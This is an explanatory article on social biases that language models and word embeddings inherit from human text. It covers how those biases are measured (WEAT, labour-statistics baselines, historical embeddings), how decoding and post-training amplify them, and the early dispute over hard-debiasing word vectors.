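# Bias That Language Models Inherit from Human Text, and Whether It Should Be Corrected

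## How a language model inherits patterns from human text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text that people wrote, much of it from the web. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up regularities about social groups, such as which jobs go with which pronouns and which names turn up near pleasant words. Such a regularity is an inherited pattern, whether harmless, accurate or prejudiced. Researchers tend to call all of these "bias", using the word more broadly and neutrally than people do in ordinary speech. For about a decade they have disagreed over whether inherited patterns should be deliberately weakened, which is called correction, and if so which ones.

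### Predicting the next word

Given some words, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the opening "so long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the end and runs the longer string through the model again. Answers to questions come out of the same loop, because in the text the model learned from, answers tend to follow questions. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English the two mostly coincide.)

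The probabilities come from a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each next word in billions of words of running text, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely next time. Facts that help with prediction end up in the weights without anyone entering them. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples that roses are flowers and that the square root of 4 is 2. Their list also includes the sentence "The professor said that he". A model trained on many sentences like this may come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

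Training does not distinguish social biases from other patterns in text. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce prediction error, so if "he" follows "the professor" more often than "she" does, the model learns to favor "he". *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) concludes that even an unbiased algorithm will produce bias from any data, because "bias is the regularities discovered". Its evidence came from word embeddings, an older and simpler technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The same reasoning applies to any system that learns by finding regularities in text.

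An essay attacking the association between men and programming puts the two words side by side, so it would probably strengthen the association in any embedding trained on it. A reader raised this problem in the comments under Princeton CITP's blog post *Language necessarily contains human biases*. A modern model takes in far more context and can learn how such essays usually proceed, but its pretraining still rewards it for matching what people write, including things they later regret writing.

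The 2016 draft also claimed that bias is meaning. Under the same post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "male" is not part of the definition of "doctor", however strongly the two correlate. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the draft with two others, conceded that the slogan might go too far, but held that a term's meaning is "exactly the expectations you have for its use". If Bryson is right, removing a word's social associations also removes some of its meaning, a loss one could hope to avoid if Daumé is right. Next-word training is closer to Bryson's view because it rewards only expectations about use.

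The expectations a model learns depend on whose writing is in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of this text. They add that the filters developers use to remove abusive material often flag harmless text in African American English.

### Training after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Developers therefore train models further. In instruction tuning, they train the model to predict words in tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or another model compare two candidate responses, and an algorithm makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one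 less likely. A last stage rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

Some developers also write principles for how a model should behave and have a model judge candidate responses against them. Most also put written instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The system prompt changes only the text from which the model predicts, not the model's weights. Any of these steps can change how a model treats social groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

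### Three baselines for one nurse

An example with invented numbers shows why people can disagree about whether the same output is biased. Suppose the training text pairs "nurse" with "she" 90% of the time and 80% of working nurses are women, while equal representation would mean 50%. A model writes a thousand stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 900 of them.

The model exactly matches the text baseline, which is the share in the training text. It overshoots the world baseline, which is the actual share in the world today, by ten points. It overshoots the equality baseline, which is the share that equal treatment or equal representation would give, by forty. If a second model wrote 650 women, that would be too few by the first two baselines and too many by the third, so one critic could demand a correction that another would think made the bias worse.

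The same is true of real cases. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had each of six models create a US chief executive 30 times. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so every model overrepresented women by either comparison, but the size of the excess depends on which one is used. The model that wrote the fewest women exceeded their share of chief executives by 44 percentage points and their share of residents by 27.

 

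Zheng and colleagues argue that no data set can settle which figure to use, because the choice depends on what the stories are for. For ordinary invented characters, they favour using figures for the resident population. They would use workforce shares only when the stated aim is to match the present workforce, as in a simulation.

Their work also shows that the equality baseline can mean giving equal weight to every resident or to every category. The two readings give nearly the same result for gender, but a religion followed by 1% of residents gets 1% of the characters under the first and as many as any other religion under the second. Switching between the readings changed the models' average scores by 0.279 to 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the generated texts stayed the same.

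The text and world baselines also differ. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, counted gendered words near the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open model OLMo. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and for most occupations the female share of gendered words was lower than women's share of workers in US labour statistics. A model that copied this text perfectly would therefore still describe the workforce inaccurately.

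### How the choice of word amplifies a pattern

In the example of the invented nurse, the model might give "she" a probability of 90% and "he" 10%. If the program draws at random in proportion to those probabilities, about 90% of the nurses will be women, but if it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be. The second result is an example of amplification, in which the output is more lopsided than the text the model learned from or the world behind that text. An occupation for which the model gives "she" a probability of only 55% would also become 100% women, which is a much larger distortion.

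Between the two methods lies a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises the odds to the power 1/*T*:

$$\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/T}$$

At *T* = 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1. At *T* = 0.5, they become 81 to 1, or nearly 99% women, and as *T* approaches zero, the share of women approaches 100%.

The effect is less clear in actual stories. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary left-to-right model, Qwen2.5, on 60 occupations. Always choosing the most likely word raised the overall share of women only from 0.786 to 0.817. Combining the occupations probably hides part of the effect, because one that rises to 100% can offset one that falls to zero. A story also establishes a character's gender over several words, such as a first name, and choosing the most likely word at each step may not produce the most likely gender.

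The same researchers found a stronger effect in diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. One of these, LLaDA, put 66% of its probability on a female manager, yet its default procedure, using the same weights, wrote one in only 21% of stories. That procedure proposes a word for every blank and keeps the most probable proposals, so it tends to discard unlikely words and try those blanks again, which favours majorities. Filling the blanks with the most probable words first also pushes toward men, because it adds male-leaning context before the first pronoun.

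Sampling at random does not guarantee variety either. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues collected over 1.5 million worker profiles from four models at their default settings. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. In 27 of 164 model-occupation pairs, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of these had a majority of women. Women are 23% of chefs in the labour statistics, but they were 59% to 100% of chefs in the profiles. Amplification explains why the profiles are uniform, but the reversals must have another cause.

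Later training likely contributes to the over-representation of women. Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo straight from pretraining under-represented women slightly more than its text did, while the version with instruction and preference training over-represented them in most occupations. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through three later stages. The odds of a female character rose to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. Women became more common across occupations, but the stereotypes persisted, with carpenters still the least likely to be women and secretaries the most. The cause of the rise remains unclear, because the instruction data held only 7.7% more female words than male and its mentions of the tested occupations leaned male.

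### Harmless, accurate and prejudiced patterns

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues examined word embeddings with a test modelled on one that psychologists give to people, and sorted the patterns they found into three kinds. Some are harmless, such as words for flowers lying nearer to pleasant words than words for insects do. Others are accurate, since the strength of the link between an occupation word and female words follows the share of women who now hold that job. The third kind is prejudiced, with names common among African Americans lying further from pleasant words than names common among European Americans.

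The same arithmetic produces all three, and Princeton CITP's post acknowledges that algorithms have no good way of telling them apart. The draft uses "prejudice" only for harmful bias and holds that people can identify it only by its consequences. The sorting therefore has to be done by people who know the society in question.

An accurate pattern can still cause harm when a model applies it. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". Google Translate once turned the Turkish for "o is a doctor" and "o is a nurse" into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". The statistics behind these guesses may have been accurate, but the translations specify a particular person's gender, which the Turkish leaves open.

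How an inherited pattern is used matters as much as the pattern itself. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues observe that associations between gender and occupation would be bad in a system that judges job applicants, but that a researcher would need them to infer from old job advertisements who did the work. What counts as prejudice is not fixed either. They also found that embeddings associate mental illness with more stigma than physical illness, and they asked, without answering, whether that is a prejudice and who should decide.

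### The question

*Science* published the finished paper in 2017. In the University of Bath's announcement, Arvind Narayanan, its third author, warned that AI could prolong old biases that society may no longer accept and that "we might be trying to move away from". His warning involves three separate disputes.

One question is whether inherited patterns should be corrected at all. Correction seems easiest to justify for prejudiced patterns and hardest for accurate ones, where it may remove true information but leaving the pattern alone may help preserve an inequality.

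Developers can try to correct bias at different stages. They can choose different text, alter the weights, adjust later training, change how the program picks words, or restrict particular uses. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues preferred to leave a system's representation of language alone and govern how it acts, and they doubted proposals to edit the embeddings. But governing only how a system acts may leave bias in its internal representations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted several models' internal representation of a user's expertise, even where tests of the output showed no disparity. When they altered that representation directly, the models' behaviour changed in a hiring task.

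The remaining dispute is about whose standard applies. Gadhia and colleagues use labour statistics as a reference point but expressly not as a target, and van der Linden and colleagues take the same view. Narayanan writes "we", and so assumes a society that knows which patterns it wants to leave behind. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a model should make an invented nurse a woman 90%, 80% or 50% of the time.

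## Measuring what past and present text carries into models

Anyone deciding which inherited patterns to correct first has to find them and judge how strong they are. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised an early and influential method for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Researchers still widely use this method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in embeddings.

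### How the test works

WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test that Anthony Greenwald and two other psychologists introduced in 1998. People taking the IAT sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker at labelling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than at doing the reverse, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person associates the ideas. Embeddings have no reaction times, so WEAT measures how close word vectors are to each other instead.

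The measure of nearness is cosine similarity. If each vector is an arrow, the cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

$$\cos(\vec w,\vec a)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec a}{\lVert\vec w\rVert\,\lVert\vec a\rVert}$$

The vectors in the 2016 draft have 300 numbers each, but two are enough for an example with invented values. Let "joy" be (1, 0), "filth" (0, 1), "rose" (0.96, 0.28) and "wasp" (0.28, 0.96). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine of "rose" and "joy" is their dot product, 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96.

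Here "rose" and "wasp" are the target words, and "joy" and "filth" are the attribute words. Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its average similarity to one set of attribute words, *A*, minus its average similarity to the other, *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

"Rose" scores 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68 and "wasp" scores −0.68. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, *X* and *Y*, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

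$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The difference is 1.36 and the standard deviation 0.68, so the effect size is 2, the largest possible value.

That effect size of 2 is meaningless. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the scores. They also showed that a tester could easily exploit this by choosing the attribute words. In their embedding, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man", both times with the maximum effect size.

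The toy case therefore needs at least one more flower and one more insect.

| Target word | Set | Similarity to "joy" | Similarity to "filth" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | flowers | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| lily | flowers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| butterfly | insects | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| wasp | insects | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

Flowers now average 0.34 and insects −0.24. Dividing the difference of 0.58 by the standard deviation of 0.49 gives an effect size of 1.19. The effect size has fallen because the sets overlap, with the butterfly scoring above the lily.

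A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than in the true split. The draft describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula regroups the target words. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways, and one of these, rose and butterfly against lily and wasp, gives a larger gap than the true split. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, which is too high to support any conclusion. The draft used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow about 126 trillion regroupings, and its p-value was below one in ten million.

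### The draft's results beside the human ones

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from published psychology research. Using existing lists matters because Ethayarajh and colleagues could reverse WEAT's result for "door" and "curtain" by choosing different gender words.

| Comparison | IAT effect size (people) | IAT participants | WEAT effect size (text) |
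|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 32 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 32 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 26 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.72 | 38,797 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 0.82 | 28,108 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.47 | 83 | 1.24 |

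Every association runs in the same direction in text as in people, but the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable. The IAT effect size is divided by the variation in people's responses, and the WEAT effect size by the variation between words. The fourth row therefore does not show that web text links women with family two and a half times as strongly as people do. The draft compares its method to knowing the average association of everyone who wrote the text without knowing how those people differ. WEAT effect sizes also cannot exceed 2, and the writers of the web are not a sample of any particular population.

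Comparing the pattern of bias across many groups is safer than comparing its size. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social categories in 600 billion tokens of online text. One theory of stereotypes holds that groups seen as warm tend not to be seen as competent. In both the embeddings and the Implicit Association Test (IAT), Kurdi and colleagues instead found that groups more strongly associated with warmth were also more strongly associated with competence.

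The row on names most resembles prejudice, but its 25 unpleasant words include "jail" and "poverty". Text that only reported unequal rates of imprisonment and poverty could move the score in the same direction as text expressing contempt. The draft includes a partial check, using names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with European American names drew 50% more interview offers than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on these names twice. The effect size was 1.50 with the long list and 1.28 with a list of eight unpleasant words, such as "nasty" and "awful", that left out "jail" and "poverty". The association therefore does not depend on those two words, although the draft makes a large assumption in treating nearness to pleasant words as a stand-in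 for a job interview.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of word frequency. In common kinds of embedding, a target word equally associated with both attribute words in the text can still get a nonzero score if one attribute word is more frequent than the other. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Some of the distortion should cancel when WEAT subtracts one target set's scores from the other's, but not necessarily all of it.

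They also found that embeddings can amplify associations in the text. On their scale, where negative numbers indicate a female association, "nurse" scored −0.190 in the text of Wikipedia and −1.047 in an embedding trained on it. For 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average strength of the association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, while it barely changed for 200 neutral words. They attribute this to indirect similarity. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Toronto" and "Melbourne", end up close together even if they seldom appear side by side, and "nurse" can be drawn toward female words in the same way. A WEAT score is therefore indirect evidence about the text.

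### Facts in the same numbers

The draft's other test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, compares the associations with real-world statistics. To score each of 50 occupation words, the researchers took its similarity to eight female words, subtracted its similarity to eight male words, and divided the result by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities. They compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in the 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For 50 androgynous names, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census was 0.84.

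These results are striking for a method that uses only which words appear near each other, and they show that ordinary web text holds a good deal of accurate information about who does which job. The correlation would still be 0.90 if the text exaggerated every occupation's lean toward men or women by the same factor, so it does not show that the text reflects the size of those leans accurately.

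These tests also do not separate fact from prejudice. The occupation test and the test of mathematics and arts use the same male and female words and nearly the same arithmetic. The first result counts as factual and the second as a stereotype because the researchers compared the first with labour statistics and the second with a psychological test. No statistic can check the pleasantness of a name, since no fact about the world makes one group's names more pleasant than another's.

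Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, partly separated fact from stereotype. For each of several dozen occupations, they had the share of women in it and a rating by online workers of how strongly people stereotype it as male or female. In an embedding trained on Google News, the share of women accounted for 45% of the variation in the occupations' gender associations, and the stereotype ratings accounted for 66%. The researchers then removed whatever the share of women could predict from both the embedding scores and the ratings. The remainders correlated at 0.81, so where the embedding's gender associations differed from what the share of women predicted, they mostly differed in the direction of the stereotype.

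In a preprint of the same work, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the stereotype ratings and the share of women in each job into a single regression. The ratings still predicted the embedding, and the share of women added nothing statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that news text follows what people believe about jobs more closely than who holds them. The part of the association that the share of women doesn't explain may not be purely prejudice, though, because the articles were written over several years, and both they and the raters may partly reflect an older workforce.

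### A century of stereotypes

When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published their 2016 draft in 2017, they dropped "necessarily" from the title's claim that language contains human biases. Those biases change over time. Garg and colleagues compared nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on Google Books and a balanced collection of American writing. They measured bias as the average distance between a list of neutral words and words for women, minus the same distance for men.

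Occupation words moved closer to words for women as women entered those occupations, mostly from the 1950s on. A given closeness score corresponded to about the same share of women in every decade, which makes comparisons across time more trustworthy. The text also had a constant lean toward men, so even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to words for men in every decade.

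The gender associations of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two neighbouring decades. From 1960, words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", slowly became more associated with women, at a rate that would have made them equally associated with women and men shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. The adjectives most associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. Results for single words are noisy, and the researchers warn against reading much into them.

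The change for Asian Americans was starker. In text from 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which belong to a different and more recent stereotype. Most measures of pleasantness would show this shift from a hostile stereotype to a milder one as progress, even though the later adjectives still stereotype Asian Americans.

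These results are less certain as a record of what people thought at the time. Garg and colleagues checked them against surveys in which Princeton students described the Chinese. Survey scores accounted for only 15% of the variation in the embeddings, though changes in the scores between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the changes in the embeddings. The embeddings also matched surveys from 1977 and 1990 only weakly for adjectives about men and women. Printed text may also differ from popular attitudes. The study covers a century of American stereotypes but leaves out African Americans, because it identifies ethnic groups by surname, and Black and White Americans share too many surnames for that method to work.

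Testing different words for the same people can also give quite different pictures of how a newspaper wrote about them. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* lists the words closest to "gay" and "homosexual" in embeddings of the *New York Times*. In 2015, the three closest to "gay" were "interracial", "sex" and "couples", while the three closest to "homosexual" were "premarital", "sexual" and "bestiality".

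Stereotypes in text vary by place as well as over time. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied WEAT, with translated word lists, to 82 Wikipedia collections and 75 web collections in different languages. Men were more strongly associated with career, mathematics and science in the text of richer and more individualistic countries. This counts against the expectation that stereotypes in text fade by themselves as countries develop.

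One of Garg and colleagues' examples shows how fact and prejudice can grow together. In embeddings of *New York Times* text from 1988 to 2005, words related to Islam were always closer to words for terrorism than words related to Christianity were, and the gap grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. A newspaper has to report who carried out an attack, but the same reports can lead a reader or a model to associate all Muslims with terrorism. The embedding doesn't separate the reported facts from that prejudice.

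### Models that keep the past on purpose

Garg and colleagues wrote in their preprint that they aimed to use the bias to study history, not to remove it. In the past two years, several groups have extended this idea from word embeddings to full language models by training them only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, explains that such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". A modern model can imitate a writer of 1913, but its training text also covers both world wars. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares this to the problem of a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the Holocaust.

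Researchers in Zurich and Cologne developed Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. They expect it to reproduce the racism and misogyny of its sources. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the project's documentation, they consider this useful for studying how people of the period expressed such views, and they plan to give only researchers access. The project's history-llms page listed no public models in May 2026.

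Other researchers have released models trained on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and warned that it reflects the values of those texts and may offend. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) described TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a model of Classical Chinese meant for research on historical language.

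Keeping later text out of the training data for historical models has proved difficult. Talkie's answers correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and included some information about the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a flaw in library records, which can date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began.

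Training after pretraining can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers when training it to follow instructions, and they concede that this inevitably shaped its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by limiting training answers to words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the", but a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

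In a model trained on old text, leaked facts from later years are much easier to detect than leaked values. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 1,744 historical events and found that it leaked at most 0.6% of those after its cutoff. They acknowledge that later social values could also have leaked, and that detecting this would require eliciting and judging specific responses. The claim that such models preserve past attitudes therefore rests mainly on their training data. It is too early to treat their opinions as measurements of opinion in 1913, especially as TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer about only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff.

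For these models, the text baseline is the right one by design. Altering the weights so that a model of 1913 treated women and men alike would destroy what its makers built it to preserve. The damage would also be hard to confine. A historian might want to know how writers of the time argued against votes for women, which words they used for the mentally ill, or what they took for granted and never argued. These unstated assumptions are the most vulnerable, because they exist only as patterns across many texts.

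Other measures can protect the public while leaving the record intact. Luo and colleagues plan safety warnings and guardrails for future public releases, and the Ranke-4B developers plan to control who has access. These measures preserve the record only if researchers can still use the unfiltered model, because a guardrail that applied to everyone would hide the same evidence that changing the weights would erase.

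Even an uncorrected model is a selective record of its period. Luo and colleagues describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". Nearly 98% of its text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it mostly reflects people who could get a book published and whose books a university chose to keep. Adding letters, or newspapers from other parts of the English-speaking world, would probably change the attitudes in the model, perhaps for the better by present standards. But it would also make the model represent 1913 more accurately, whereas training it toward present values would make it less accurate.

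Ordinary chatbots raise a milder version of the same problem. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that their training data includes Victorian advertisements and medieval Persian poetry as well as Reddit posts, and argues that this makes language models historical texts themselves. Correcting a chatbot to treat job applicants more fairly could also make it a worse guide to what Victorian advertisers assumed about women.

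## Removing gender from word vectors, and the first dispute over correction

Researchers began arguing over this kind of loss in the summer of 2016, when a team from Boston University and Microsoft proposed removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do it with a few steps of algebra on an already trained embedding. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, whose draft came out a few weeks later, thought this was the wrong thing to change. Language models have since replaced word embeddings in most products, but the disagreement continues.

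### Finding the gender direction and subtracting it

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with an embedding trained on Google News, which represents each word as 300 numbers. They imagined a search engine that uses it to rank the web pages of computer science students. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names, so if two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, John's would rank higher. They wanted to make words such as "programmer" and "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", while keeping "mother" female and football words near each other.

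Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow pointing roughly from male to female. "Woman" minus "man" gives a slightly different arrow, partly because "man" has other uses, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore took ten such pairs and computed the single direction that best fits all ten differences. If *μᵢ* is the midpoint of pair *Dᵢ*, this gender direction, *g*, is the direction of length 1 in which the following matrix stretches vectors most (its top eigenvector):

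$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{w\in D_i}\frac{(\vec w-\mu_i)(\vec w-\mu_i)^{\top}}{2}$$

Next they separated words that are gendered by definition from the rest. They used dictionary definitions to identify 218 gendered words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases. They treated everything else as neutral, but acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi" is a hard case, for example, because Reform congregations recognise female rabbis.

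The algorithm then neutralises each neutral word by subtracting its gender component and stretching what remains back to length 1:

$$\vec w\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

This is not enough, because "she" and "he" may also differ in ways other than gender. A second step, equalising, replaces each gendered pair with two vectors that differ only along *g*. If *μ* is the pair's midpoint and *ν* = *μ* − (*μ* · *g*)*g* is the part of it unrelated to gender, the new vectors are:

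$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nu-\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

Consider an example with two word pairs and invented two-dimensional vectors. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.6, 0.8), "woman" (0.6, 0.8) and "man" (−0.8, 0.6). The differences within the pairs are (1.4, −0.2) and (1.4, 0.2), so the direction that best fits both is *g* = (1, 0). Let "nurse" be (0.28, 0.96), which leans female by 0.28. Neutralising removes the 0.28 to give (0, 0.96), then rescales the vector to length 1, giving (0, 1). The midpoint of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7), and setting its gender component to zero gives *ν* = (0, 0.7). Equalising then moves "she" to about (0.71, 0.7) and "he" to about (−0.71, 0.7).

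| Stage | Similarity of "nurse" to "she" | Similarity of "nurse" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After neutralising | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalising | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone would have made "nurse" lean male, because in this example "he" has more in common with "nurse" apart from gender. (With only two dimensions, "doctor" and "carpenter" could also end up at (0, 1), on top of "nurse". A real embedding has 299 other dimensions to keep them apart.)

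Equalising also erases some differences worth keeping, such as the fact that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. For uses where this matters, Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

### Ratings before and after

To test the method, the researchers generated analogies. A program searched for pairs of words *x* and *y* whose difference points the same way as "she" minus "he", counting only words fairly close to each other:

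$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(\overrightarrow{she}-\overrightarrow{he},\;\vec x-\vec y)&\text{if }\lVert\vec x-\vec y\rVert\le 1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least half of them called 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 pairs (19%) stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry". Neutralising and equalising, together called "hard debiasing", reduced the stereotyped share to 6% and left the number of appropriate pairs about the same. The completion of the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed: the first went from 62.3 to 62.4, the second went from 54.5 to 54.1, and the third stayed at 57.0.

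The algebra nearly guarantees fewer stereotyped pairs. Once "she" and "he" are equalised, their difference lies along *g*. The difference between two neutral words has no component along *g*, so every pair of neutral words scores zero. Only pairs with at least one word from the gendered list can still have a nonzero score. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the procedure worked as designed, but weak evidence about stereotypes that don't show up along *g*.

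The analogies also drew criticism. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the usual program for solving them cannot return a word from the question, so it cannot answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. When they lifted this restriction, the program returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" instead of the famous "homemaker". Kai-Wei Chang, who wrote the original paper with Bolukbasi and colleagues, replied on the paper's web page that the team had discussed this problem in their appendix and had designed a different formula because of it.

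The formula's answers also depend on its distance limit and the size of the vocabulary. By varying both, Nissim and colleagues got answers to the doctor question ranging from "nurse" and "midwife" to "gynecologist" and "doctors". The analogy in the 2016 title is a poor example of a real pattern. Nissim and colleagues still hold that embeddings contain human biases, and results from WEAT, which doesn't rely on analogies, support them.

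### Changing the vectors or changing what systems do

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that one should therefore "debias society rather than word embeddings". They answered that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, that less biased ones might help reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not amplify that bias.

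Bolukbasi and colleagues hoped that debiasing word vectors would affect society, but their paper has no evidence that it does. Their argument about amplification is stronger, but it justifies less than they proposed. To stop a system from exaggerating a pattern, a developer would only need to bring the pattern down to the text baseline or the world baseline. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, which is an equality baseline. They granted that the link between men and programming could be statistically useful for some purposes, but given the risk of amplifying discrimination, they still recommended that people "err on the side of neutrality".

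In an early reply, Bryson (2016) asked who should choose the new associations, whether technology companies should set norms for language, and whether the law would regulate them. Bryson, who was then finishing the August draft, wanted to give people measurements they could use to change their culture deliberately. In Bryson's view, the other team's proposal would make AI a source of "injected subliminal cultural change". Adam Kalai of Microsoft said in KPBS's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016) that the team offered a technique and was "not going to choose what is a good bias". But someone has to make that choice before the technique can be used, because it needs a list of words that should be neutral.

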